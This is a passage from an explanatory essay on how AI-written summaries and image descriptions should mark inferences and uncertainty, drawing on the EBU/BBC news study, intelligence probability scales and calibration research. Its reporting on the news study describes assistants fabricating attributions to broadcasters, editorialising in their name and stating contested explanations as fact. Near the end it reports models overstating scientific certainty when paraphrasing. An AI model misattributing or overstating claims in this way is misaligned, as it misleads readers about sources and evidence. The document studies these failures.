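The strict rule is sensible for motives, but in one respect it is too lenient. If the transport ministry's own document gave sustainability as the goal, a summary could state as fact that this was why the ministry acted. That claim would be faithful to the document but could be false, because a ministry that wanted to save money might also describe its policy as green. A journalist would write "The ministry said the policy was meant to address sustainability", which is true whatever the real motive was.

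AI assistants have made this mistake with news. In 2025, one was asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs and repeated the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it. The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC.

In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. They asked each assistant to use their own organisation's reporting where possible. They rated 2,709 answers on five criteria, marking each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each criterion. The table shows the share of answers with significant issues, and the lowest and highest shares among the 23 sets of ratings, one for each broadcaster and language.

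| Problem | All answers | Lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sourcing, such as a cited page that lacks the claim | 31% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy | 20% | 8–40% |
| Missing context | 14% | 4–24% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 1–17% |
| Editorialising in the broadcaster's name | 6% | 2–15% |
| Any of these | 45% | 26–67% |

The figure for editorialising covers only the 2,221 answers that referred to the broadcaster's own content. It includes answers that added a judgement missing from the cited report. For example, Perplexity wrote that Trump had used a "politically motivated formula" for the tariffs, citing two reports by the German broadcaster ZDF, neither of which described it that way.

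Sourcing problems were so common largely because of Gemini. 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini often credited a broadcaster with a claim without linking to any report that contained it. It also described the Swedish broadcaster SVT as a critic of the Hungarian leader Viktor Orbán, when SVT had only reported other people's criticism. The EBU and BBC acknowledge that asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting may have encouraged this. Still, the answers show that an attribution can be fabricated too, and adding "according to SVT" to a guess makes it look better supported while introducing a second false claim.

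Results varied widely among the questions about motives. Excluding sourcing issues, 16% of answers about why Trump wanted to buy Greenland had significant issues, as did 16% of those about why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits and 46% of those about why the United States bombed Yemen. The EBU and BBC suggest that the assistants struggled with the complicated timeline in Yemen and did better on stories that changed little. Asking about a motive therefore didn't by itself make a question difficult.

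The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 times, or 0.5%, including extra questions chosen by individual broadcasters. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini filled a gap with an explanation when "we don't know" would have been accurate.

These ratings have limits. The wide ranges in the table may partly reflect how strictly each set of journalists judged, and the journalists worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences. The assistants have also changed since the earlier tests. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers that presented opinion as fact fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% in mid-2025. The partners hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, 2026) was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026. By then, 10% of people in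 a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news, up from about 7% a year earlier.

### Four ways to write about the manager

A writer can deal with the manager's motive in four ways. Neither the memo nor the article names anyone who gives a reason, so the attributed version uses a hypothetical letter in the file from the supplier's owner. The last column shows the effect of finding an email that proves the manager had decided to cancel a week before the article appeared.

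| Version | Wording | What the writer vouches for | After the email |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fact | The manager cancelled the contract because of a critical newspaper article. | The manager's reason | False |
| Attributed | The supplier's owner said the manager cancelled because of a critical newspaper article. | The owner's statement | True, but the owner was wrong |
| Marked inference | A critical article may have prompted the cancellation, as it appeared two days earlier. The manager gave no reason. | The dates, and a real possibility that the article mattered | The writer withdraws the inference |
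| Timing alone | The manager cancelled the contract two days after a newspaper criticised the supplier. | The dates | True, but misleading |

Stating the motive as fact would require evidence that the file doesn't contain. Even a memo in which the manager blamed the article would only support "The manager said it was because of the article", because people often have reasons to hide their motives.

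The attributed version makes the owner responsible for the claim about motive, but the writer still has to consider whether the owner could know. An owner who had discussed the cancellation with the manager would be a useful source, but one who had only noticed the dates would be guessing like everyone else, and quoting that guess would make it seem more reliable than it is. The writer should therefore say how the owner claims to know, or that the letter doesn't explain it. If there were no letter, "reportedly because of the article" would be a fabricated attribution, since nobody would have reported it.

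Marking the inference lets readers judge the evidence themselves. The wording here should be no stronger than "may have", because the supplier's own failings could explain both the article and the cancellation. The writer still chose to mention one possible motive, so this version suits a reader who asked about the cause better than one who wants a neutral summary.

The dates prove every word of a summary that reports only the timing, but most readers will still conclude from it that the article caused the cancellation. They assume that a writer mentions only what is relevant, and the article has no obvious relevance unless it influenced the manager. If the summary had read "The manager cancelled the contract two days after the office party", they would wonder what had happened at the party.

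This version can also escape correction. When the email turns up, the writer can say that the sentence was true and never mentioned a cause, even though it left readers with the same false belief as the factual version. In the EBU and BBC study, the assistant Copilot similarly ran together Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to Trump and the argument over whether he had given a Nazi salute, which misleadingly implied that the argument had caused the resignation.

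Literal truth may not protect the writer in court either. Reuters gives the example of a report that Mr X often visits 10 ABC Street, which can be defamatory if some readers know that the address is a den of vice. A publisher who can prove the visits but not what they imply will lose the defence of truth. The manager's case is simpler, because readers need no special knowledge to draw the conclusion.

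Leaving out the article avoids the insinuation and is the right choice if the user asked only what the memo contains. In a summary of the whole file, a better wording would be "The manager cancelled the supplier's contract in a memo without giving a reason. The file also contains a newspaper article from two days earlier that criticised the supplier." Readers may still connect the two, but they could also conclude that the summary mentions the article only because it was in the file. If the file also showed that the company reviewed all its contracts that day, the summary should mention that too, because readers who learn of only one possible influence are likely to take it for the real one.

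## How to put an inference's support into words

The sentence "A critical article may have prompted the cancellation, as it appeared two days earlier" marks its inference twice. "May have" shows that the writer is uncertain, and the clause about the date gives the reason for the suspicion. Words such as "apparently" show that the writer inferred something, but not how likely it is or what the evidence is. A describer could use any of these devices for the woman at the desk.

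| Device | Wording | What it tells the reader | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedge | She is probably sitting. | How likely the writer thinks it is | Why the writer thinks so |
| Evidential mark | She is apparently sitting. | That the writer did not see it directly | The evidence and its strength |
| Stated ground | She is sitting, judging by her height against the desk. | Which evidence the writer used | How likely the conclusion is |

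Stating the ground for an inference lets readers look for facts that would undermine it. Suppose a description infers that a woman is sitting, but a reader knows that every desk in her office is at standing height. "Probably" doesn't tell the reader whether the writer allowed for this. "Judging by her height against the desk" shows that the writer assumed a desk of ordinary height, so the reader can reject the inference. If the writer had mentioned the top of a chair behind her shoulders, the reader could have kept the conclusion.

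A hedge is more useful to someone who can't judge the evidence, such as a blind user who doesn't know how far a seated person's shoulders usually rise above a desk. "Apparently" is the weakest of the three in English because it can also mean that somebody told the writer, as in "Apparently the manager cancelled because of the article."

The devices work well together as long as the hedge covers only the inference. "A woman is probably sitting at an office desk" leaves it unclear whether the desk is in doubt too. "A woman is behind an office desk. She is probably sitting, judging by her height against it" limits the doubt to her posture.

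A model can also fabricate a reason for its inference. If it writes "sitting" for anyone behind any desk, her height played no part in the inference, and citing it would be fabrication even though it is visible. A developer could test this by editing the picture so that she looks much taller relative to the desk and checking whether the description changes.

### Languages that require evidential marks

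English speakers can leave out how they know something, but speakers of some other languages must indicate it whenever they use certain verb forms. In Turkish, someone who saw Kemal arrive says "Kemal geldi". Someone who has only seen his coat in the hall, or heard the news from somebody else, says "Kemal gelmiş". Both sentences translate as "Kemal came".

Tuyuca, spoken in Colombia and Brazil, has five categories of verb endings, which show whether the speaker saw something, perceived it through another sense, inferred it from visible traces, heard it from someone or assumed it from what is usual. A Tuyuca speaker would use different endings for an inference from the woman's elbows on the desk and an assumption based on how office workers behave. In English, "probably" covers both, although the first has much better support.

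### Does "must" weaken a claim?

Linguists disagree about whether "must" hedges a sentence like "She must be sitting". On the traditional view, "It must be raining" is a weaker claim than "It's raining". People who can see the rain don't say "must", so the word seems to express some doubt.

Von Fintel and Gillies (2010), in *Must . . . Stay . . . Strong!*, reject this view. They treat "It must be raining" as stronger than "It is almost certainly raining", and argue that "must" only signals that the speaker reached the conclusion by inference. In one of their examples, someone who knows that a ball is in one of three boxes, and has ruled out two, can naturally say "It must be in the third", even though no doubt remains. Von Fintel and Gillies compare "must" to the evidential markers of other languages. A listener may still hear doubt in "must", since inferences go wrong more often than observations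 do.

Critics have replied with an experiment about lotteries. Most participants accepted a "must" sentence that ruled out an outcome, although they had been told the outcome was possible. Far fewer accepted matching sentences with "know" or "certain". This suggests that "must" tolerates a little doubt. But "It must be raining, but it might not be" sounds like a contradiction, which is hard to explain if "must" is weak. In *Still going strong* (2021), von Fintel and Gillies respond to newer defences of the traditional view and maintain that if it must be raining, it is raining.

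If "must" is as strong as "is", "She must be sitting" is false whenever she is standing, so a describer needs as much evidence for it as for "She is sitting". A describer who is only 80% sure should write "probably", which everyone agrees is weaker than a flat statement.

### The American intelligence standard

Intelligence analysts often write for people who can't inspect the evidence, as describers do. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, is usually known as ICD 203. It gives analysts two sets of terms for the same seven ranges of probability:

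| Probability | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Analysts should use one set of terms, and a report that mixes sets must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. "May" is not on the scale. In an older CIA survey, analysts most often took "may" to mean 50%, but they agreed less on its meaning than on that of "almost certainly".

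ODNI also separates likelihood, the chance that something is true, from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence and reasoning behind the estimate are. For example, someone who has tested a coin thoroughly can have high confidence that heads has an even chance. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. A describer following this rule would write "She is likely sitting" and then, in a second sentence, "Confidence in this estimate is low, because the picture ends at her chest."

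The directive further requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments. They should state any assumption that bridges an important gap, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, name evidence that would change the judgment. For the photograph, that might look like this:

- Information: A woman is visible from the chest up behind an office desk.
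- Assumption: The desk is of ordinary height.
- Judgment: She is likely sitting.
- What would change the judgment: A picture showing that the desk is at standing height.

This is too long for most captions but would suit a case file whose conclusion someone will act on. The last line states what would defeat the inference, so later readers don't have to work out what it depended on. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong, so hedging everything equally would break the rules too.

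### Estimating the probability

To choose the right hedge, a model first needs the probability that a claim is true. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026), a paper from Johns Hopkins University, defines a task called UMUI for estimating it. A model receives a claim and a text, a recording, a video or some combination of these, and estimates the probability that the claim is true given only that evidence. A claim that is plausible in general but unsupported by the source should get a low probability.

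These two instructions can conflict. If a source has no bearing on a claim, then by the rules of probability

P(claim | source) = P(claim)

"The woman is breathing", the earlier example of a likely claim with little support, would therefore stay near 100% but get a low score under the second instruction. A describer needs support to help decide whether the claim belongs in the description, and probability to help decide how to hedge it.

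The researchers trained a small model, CLUE, for the task. To produce training labels, a larger model judged each claim five times, and they combined the answers. CLUE divides the range from 0 to 1 into 100 levels, gives each level a weight and calculates the weighted average:

p = Σ (value of level × weight of level)

If it gave weights of 20%, 50% and 30% to the levels 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, its estimate would be 0.12 + 0.40 + 0.27 = 0.79.

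On videos with sound, CLUE's mean squared error against human judgments was 0.079, compared with 0.152 for a general model with more than twice as many parameters. The square root of 0.079 is about 0.28, so a typical error was around 28 percentage points. An error of that size is enough to turn 90% into 62%, or "very likely" into "likely" on the intelligence scale. Only four annotators provided the human judgments, which covered ten topics.

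The model did use the video, though. When the researchers removed it and left only the claim, the model's accuracy on yes-or-no judgments about what the video supported fell from 74.6% to 46.5%.

### Turning the number into a word

The next step is to find a word that readers will take to mean roughly the right number. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, give models a list of 17 hedges with the average probability that people assigned to each in a survey. "Likely" is at 0.71 and "almost certain" at 0.92. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, use a different scale, which they based on psychological studies of such words. The scales disagree about what to write:

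| Probability | ICD 203 | Closest in *MetaFaith* | Eikema and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | Very likely | Almost certain | Certain |
| 75% | Likely | We believe | Quite likely |
| 60% | Likely | Better than even | Likely |
| 50% | Roughly even chance | About even | Possible |
| 7% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance | Impossible |

The last column is hard to defend at the extremes. A describer who wrote "certain" for claims that were 92% likely would be wrong about one time in twelve, and a claim with a 7% chance of being true is not impossible.

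Even a sensible scale for matching hedges to probabilities gives only readers' average interpretation. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, note that one reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% and another 70%. They collected 50,000 ratings of hedged sentences, then discarded those too far from the average given by their most reliable raters, which left 12,762. Their program for converting hedges into numbers agrees well with the remaining ratings, but the filtering had already removed much of the disagreement among readers.

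An organisation can reduce the problem by publishing its scale beside its descriptions or by adding the number, as in "She is likely (about 70%) sitting". A number is useful only if the estimate is good, and CLUE's typical error suggests that "about 70%" would often be too precise.

### Scoring the match between words and confidence

Developers also need to check whether a model's wording matches its own confidence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score for this. They split a response R into assertions A and calculate

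faithfulness(R) = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

where n is the number of assertions. Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give the assertion after reading only the response. Confidence, conf(A), comes from asking the model the same question again, usually 20 times, and counting how many of the new answers contradict the assertion:

conf(A) = 1 − (contradicting answers / all new answers)

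Unlike in work on summaries, a faithful sentence here is one that matches the model's confidence, whether or not the source supports it.

Suppose a model describes the woman as sitting, but 6 of 20 new descriptions have her standing, so its confidence is 0.7. "She is sitting" has a decisiveness of 1 and therefore scores 0.7. With the survey values, "She is almost certainly sitting" scores 0.78 and "She is likely sitting" scores 0.99. Excessive caution also lowers the score, so "It is unlikely that she is sitting" scores only 0.51.

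Averaging can hide a bad sentence in a long description. If nine other assertions describe what is plainly visible and the model states them with full confidence, the unmarked "She is sitting" lowers the score for the whole description only to 0.97. A developer should look at the inferred sentences separately.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues sort responses into ten groups by confidence and average the groups' scores into a measure they call cMFG. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5, because its score in each group equals its confidence in that group. All five models they tested, which are now long out of date, did little better than that with ordinary prompts. When they told the models to hedge if uncertain, the best result was 0.70.

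However, a cMFG above 0.5 doesn't prove that hedges follow confidence. A model that described every answer as having an even chance would have a decisiveness of 0.5 throughout. Its confidence would differ from that by 0.25 on average across the groups, so it would get

1 − 0.25 = 0.75

without distinguishing anything it knew from anything it didn't. Good scores therefore need a second check that the model actually varies its hedges.

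*MetaFaith* illustrates the problem. It tells a model that it has a precise sense of its own uncertainty and gives it the list of hedges. On questions about little-known people and works, this raised the score of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, from 0.57 to 0.75. The list alone raised it to 0.69, so most of the gain did not depend on the flattering description. Three graduate students preferred the new answers to the ordinary hedged ones in 83% of comparisons, which is some evidence of real improvement. But the model would also have scored 0.75 by saying that every answer had a 50% chance of being right.

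### Training a model to hedge

Asking a model the same question 20 times is expensive, so Eikema and colleagues trained models to choose a suitable hedge in a single answer. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its own training examples in five steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Split the answer into assertions.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each assertion from how often its other answers contradict it.
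4. Choose the hedge for that level of confidence.
5. Rewrite the answer with the hedge included.

They asked the model each of 5,654 questions ten times, and skipped the second step because nearly all the answers contained only one assertion. They then trained the model on its own hedged answers. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, since the hedges depend only on how much the model's answers agree with each other. The aim is to change how the model words its beliefs without changing the beliefs.

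For OLMo 2 13B, an open model, cMFG rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the kind of question used in training, and to 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions. Telling the original model to hedge gave only 0.58 to 0.60. The share of correct answers fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence at the end worked less well than building it into the answer, perhaps because the result reads less naturally.

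The model used "impossible" in 34% of its answers, "somewhat doubtful" in 16% and "very likely" in 7.5%. If it had assigned the same mixture of hedges at random, it would have scored about 0.63, taking the middle of each hedge's range as its decisiveness. Its actual score of 0.78 is good evidence that its hedges followed its confidence, even though an unvarying hedge would have scored 0.75.

Some of the hedged answers are still unhelpful. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director." This accurately reflects the model's low confidence in its best guess, but it doesn't tell the user who directed the film. The description "It is unlikely that she is sitting" would have the same fault if the model had not settled on any posture. "The picture does not show whether she is sitting" would be more useful, but the scoring method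 excludes responses that decline to answer, so this one would get no credit.

### Do newer models hedge reliably?

Tao and colleagues compared hedges with correctness instead of with the model's own confidence. A model is calibrated if its claims are true as often as its wording suggests. To measure calibration, they converted each hedge to a number, grouped the answers by that number and calculated the expected calibration error:

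ECE = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

If a model worded 100 claims at 70% confidence and only half were true, the error for that group would be 0.2. A second measure is how often a randomly chosen right answer was worded more confidently than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives results on short, deliberately hard factual questions, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an instruction to hedge when uncertain.

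| Model, all from 2025 | Calibration error | Right answer worded more confidently |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 → 0.20 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 → 0.19 | 0.51 → 0.70 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.48 → 0.34 | 0.76 → 0.81 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.53 |

The instruction to hedge helped Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but GPT-5 hardly at all, so a developer can't assume it will work and has to test it on the model being used. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 hedged better when it reasoned before answering.

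A model might use hedges differently from people but still consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was 90%, readers could learn what it meant by the word. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained it, then checked whether the average still held for new questions.

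The code linking hedges to confidence held up fairly well on questions of the same kind, with an average error of 0.11 for GPT-5. Applying the averages from one set of questions to a different set raised that error to 0.26, so a reader who had learned the code on history questions might misread it on science questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but largely because its hedges all meant nearly the same thing, and a code is of little use if "possibly" and "very likely" convey almost equal confidence.

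Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across sets of questions. Liu and Cohan found that much of this consistency came from sentences with no hedge, which they had counted as a category. When they excluded those sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. These models distinguished hedging from not hedging much better than they distinguished one hedge from another. Readers of their descriptions could reasonably take "probably" as a sign of some doubt, but should not rely much on the difference between "probably" and "possibly".

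These tests used written questions, and none of the models is among the strongest of late 2026. Hedges about pictures could be better or worse.

### Confident and wrong

If a model has learned to write "sitting" for anyone behind a desk, all 20 of its new descriptions will agree, so its confidence will be 1. The unmarked "She is sitting" will then get a perfect faithfulness score even if she is standing. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not prevent such errors. In Pawar and colleagues' tests on financial texts, the model's hallucinated answers almost always agreed with one another, which suggests that such errors can be common.

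Wording can also be calibrated without being faithful. Suppose a model is right about posture in 70% of cropped photographs and writes "likely" every time. The word matches its overall accuracy. But if the model described each photograph several times, its descriptions might all agree for some photographs and split evenly for others, and "likely" doesn't tell the reader which kind they are looking at.

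A developer has to match a model's words to its confidence and, separately, match its confidence to the truth. *MetaFaith* found only a weak to moderate connection between these two qualities in most of the 16 models tested. The cMFG score measures how well words match confidence, and two techniques designed to improve calibration to the truth lowered it to between 0.10 and 0.29 in the four smaller models on which researchers tried them.

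The second job requires right answers. For posture, these can come from full-length photographs that are cropped for the test. If claims made with 90% confidence were true only 70% of the time, the system could say "likely" instead of "very likely". The correction would apply only to similar pictures, so one based on office photographs might fail for photographs of bars, where people often stand. There is no comparable test for the manager's motive, so claims about it can't be corrected this way.

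### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and should be open about how confident it is and how it reached its conclusions. It also discourages deliberate vagueness, which rules out hedging a well-supported claim merely to avoid blame.

The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its rule of thumb is that a model should mention uncertainty when it would or should affect what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could have serious consequences. An unhedged "She is sitting" might therefore be acceptable in a holiday album but not in a disability claim.

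A confident wrong answer can get full marks under the faithfulness score if the model always repeats it, but it comes last in OpenAI's ranking. The invented values used earlier to describe the woman's posture follow that ranking.

The ranking alone doesn't determine when to drop the hedge, because that depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next. With the earlier values, which set the cost of an unmarked error at 9, the unmarked sentence was best above about 95%. If that cost were only 2, the order would stay the same, but the unmarked sentence would beat the marked one, still worth 0.6 if true and −1 if false, when

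p − 2(1 − p) > 0.6p − (1 − p)

which is true above about 71%. Two models could both follow OpenAI's ranking, and one would write "She is sitting" where the other wrote "She is probably sitting".

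## How readers respond to hedged statements

The values for "She is probably sitting" were based on the assumption that a hedged mistake does less harm because readers rely on it less. Experiments show that readers often do rely less on hedged claims, but they don't always discount the claims they should. How well they judge depends largely on whether they can check the source. A sighted reader can look at the photograph of the woman at the desk, but a blind reader who has only the caption must judge it by its wording and whatever else they know.

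### Captions that blind readers could not check

In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017), MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues watched six blind or nearly blind people read 14 tweets with automatically captioned pictures. Four of the captions were completely wrong. The researchers had warned the participants that a computer wrote the captions and that some would be wrong. The worst captions also began with phrases like "I'm not really confident, but I think it's".

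Participants noticed these phrases but still explained away the mistakes. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton rejected the idea that "our best days are behind us". The picture showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant decided that the skateboarder must be an older man. Another tweet asked why Italy wasn't kinder to gay people. Its picture showed two statues of David, altered so that one had an arm around the other, but the caption described a person holding a tennis racquet. A participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay. Both participants looked for the best explanation of an odd tweet but didn't consider that the caption might be wrong.

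People's statements about checking are also a poor guide to what they do. The participant who imagined the older skateboarder said she always confirmed a picture with her daughter before sharing it, but she also said she would probably have shared this one.

MacLeod and colleagues then tested different wordings online with 100 blind or visually impaired Twitter users. Some captions emphasised the chance of being right, as in "There's an 80% chance that's a cat", and others the chance of error, as in "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat". Using words instead of percentages made no significant difference.

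When a caption fitted its tweet badly, wording that emphasised possible error lowered trust from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale and rated helpfulness from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. The effect sizes (r) were 0.17 and 0.16, which researchers usually call small. The wording did not change how much people trusted the captions overall.

MacLeod and colleagues recommend wording that emphasises the chance of error, since all four of the captions that fit their tweets badly were at least partly wrong. But the same wording made captions that fit well seem more helpful, and at least two of those four were wrong as well. One described a pair of otters as a bear, and another mentioned broccoli where the picture showed pasta with pesto. The hedge apparently led readers to rely more on context, which can reveal an out-of-place error, such as a tennis racquet in a tweet about Italy, but not a plausible one.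 If a caption for an office photograph said "She is probably sitting", context would seldom reveal that the woman was standing.

### Readers who can look up the answer

An experiment in September 2023 tested how hedges affect readers who can search the internet. The 404 American participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them received answers from an AI search tool, and half of those answers were wrong. Two groups saw hedges on some of the answers, worded either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

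| What participants received | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges had a statistically significant effect. They offset almost all the harm from the wrong answers, but people who saw no AI answers still did slightly better.

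Part of the benefit probably came from participants checking the answers. In the group with first-person hedges, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A blind reader with only a caption cannot check a hedged claim this way, so these results may not apply to them.

More detailed marks can have the opposite effect. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions of the same kind, with links and a search tool. One group saw plain AI answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a bar for the whole answer, a number for each step in a diagram of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

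The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because the unshaded words looked as if something had verified them. The figures for reasoning steps made people search and open links less, as though they were a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays differed in both appearance and detail, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

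### What readers think a model knows

A hedge can help only if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers could identify those answers. Their 301 participants read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

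The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance, but readers of the ordinary explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. The models are out of date, but the result shows that explanations may convey little of a model's confidence to readers.

Steyvers and colleagues showed other participants explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's own confidence, participants were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this using ratings they had already collected and did not test a system that chose its phrases.

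Being better at judging the AI did not help participants give better answers, since they could doubt an answer without having a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) contains the clearest test of well-placed hedges. In its puzzle, a person tells an AI which piece to place but can't see the AI's board. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1, about 64% of them wrong, and asked whether they would accept each move or step in.

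| What participants received | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

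People who saw only the original message could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description helped because they knew which piece they wanted and could compare the description with it.

The well-placed hedges worked about as well as seeing the board, but the researchers placed them by looking up which moves were wrong, which no real system can do. The hedges' extra effect on wrong moves overall was also statistically borderline.

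### Showing where descriptions disagree

So far, few studies have directly tested hedged image descriptions. *CANVAS* (2026), a project that generates descriptions of artworks, lists how hedged wording affects blind people's trust as a question for future work.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested a different kind of mark by asking 15 blind or low-vision people to find unreliable claims in AI descriptions of nine difficult pictures. For each picture, participants received one description, a list of nine descriptions from three models, or a merged version that also summarised where the nine agreed and disagreed.

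Participants flagged 0.53 claims per picture with one description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the merged version. Their reliability rating fell from 5.78 out of 7 with one description to 3.93 with the merged version. Only 13 of the 118 claims they flagged with the merged version were false alarms. Nine descriptions also contain more mistakes than one, which probably explains some of the increase in flagged claims.

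Like asking one model the same question repeatedly, this method misses a default inference that every description makes.

Many blind users already compare descriptions themselves. Participants in *Say It My Way* (2026) repeated questions about colours and tried several AI tools, but preferred a sighted person's confirmation for things like medication labels. Checking a description is therefore often possible, but it takes time or another person's help. Users interviewed in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often could not tell whether a bad description came from the model or from their own photograph, and tended to blame themselves.

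### One hedge, different readings

Hedging can fail because readers understand the same words differently. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how many readers would rely on an answer after various opening phrases. When the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 4% relied on it, compared with 96% for "I am certain it's". Readers split almost evenly on "I'm pretty sure it's", with 52% relying on the answer.

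Some of that split may reflect how cautious people are, not how they understand "pretty sure". *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured interpretation more directly by showing 129 people pairs of texts and asking which sounded more certain. Agreement was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A developer who chooses a word that readers take to mean 75% on average can therefore still mislead many of them.

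### Too many hedges, or hedges in the wrong places

A hedge also tells readers little if it appears as often on right claims as on wrong ones. Its value as a warning depends on the ratio

P(hedge | claim is wrong) / P(hedge | claim is right)

A model that hedges every claim hedges correct and incorrect ones alike, so its hedges don't help readers decide which claims to doubt. One participant in MacLeod and colleagues' study found the confidence phrases the least useful part of the captions, because people already know that a computer wrote them.

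The hedges based on GPT-4.1's own uncertainty were not much better at marking wrong moves. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, 69% of the moves with these hedges were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. Readers took the hedges seriously anyway. Acceptance of correct moves fell from 87% to 49% when they carried one, although this comparison involved only 13 moves.

Hedging some claims can also make the others look safer. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study considered a description very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", but that description was among those with the most factual errors. A caption that reads "An assistant is probably sitting at her desk" could have the same effect. The reader may doubt that she is sitting but accept that she is an assistant, even though her job is the weaker inference.

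### How qualifiers disappear in retelling

Even a well-chosen hedge may not reach the final reader. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people overstate about 30% of scientific findings when they pass them on through the media. To see whether AI models do the same, the researchers had five models rewrite 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Another model judged whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original.

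Depending on the model, paraphrasing changed the certainty of 38–64% of the scientific sentences, and rewriting them as news changed the certainty of 44–75%. Phrases such as "Scientists have discovered" often replaced more careful wording. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. In one radiology example, a lung disease that the report gave as a possible explanation was restated as the definite explanation.

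Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the medical sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of raising a sentence's certainty, and no later one lowered it again, the figure after five would be

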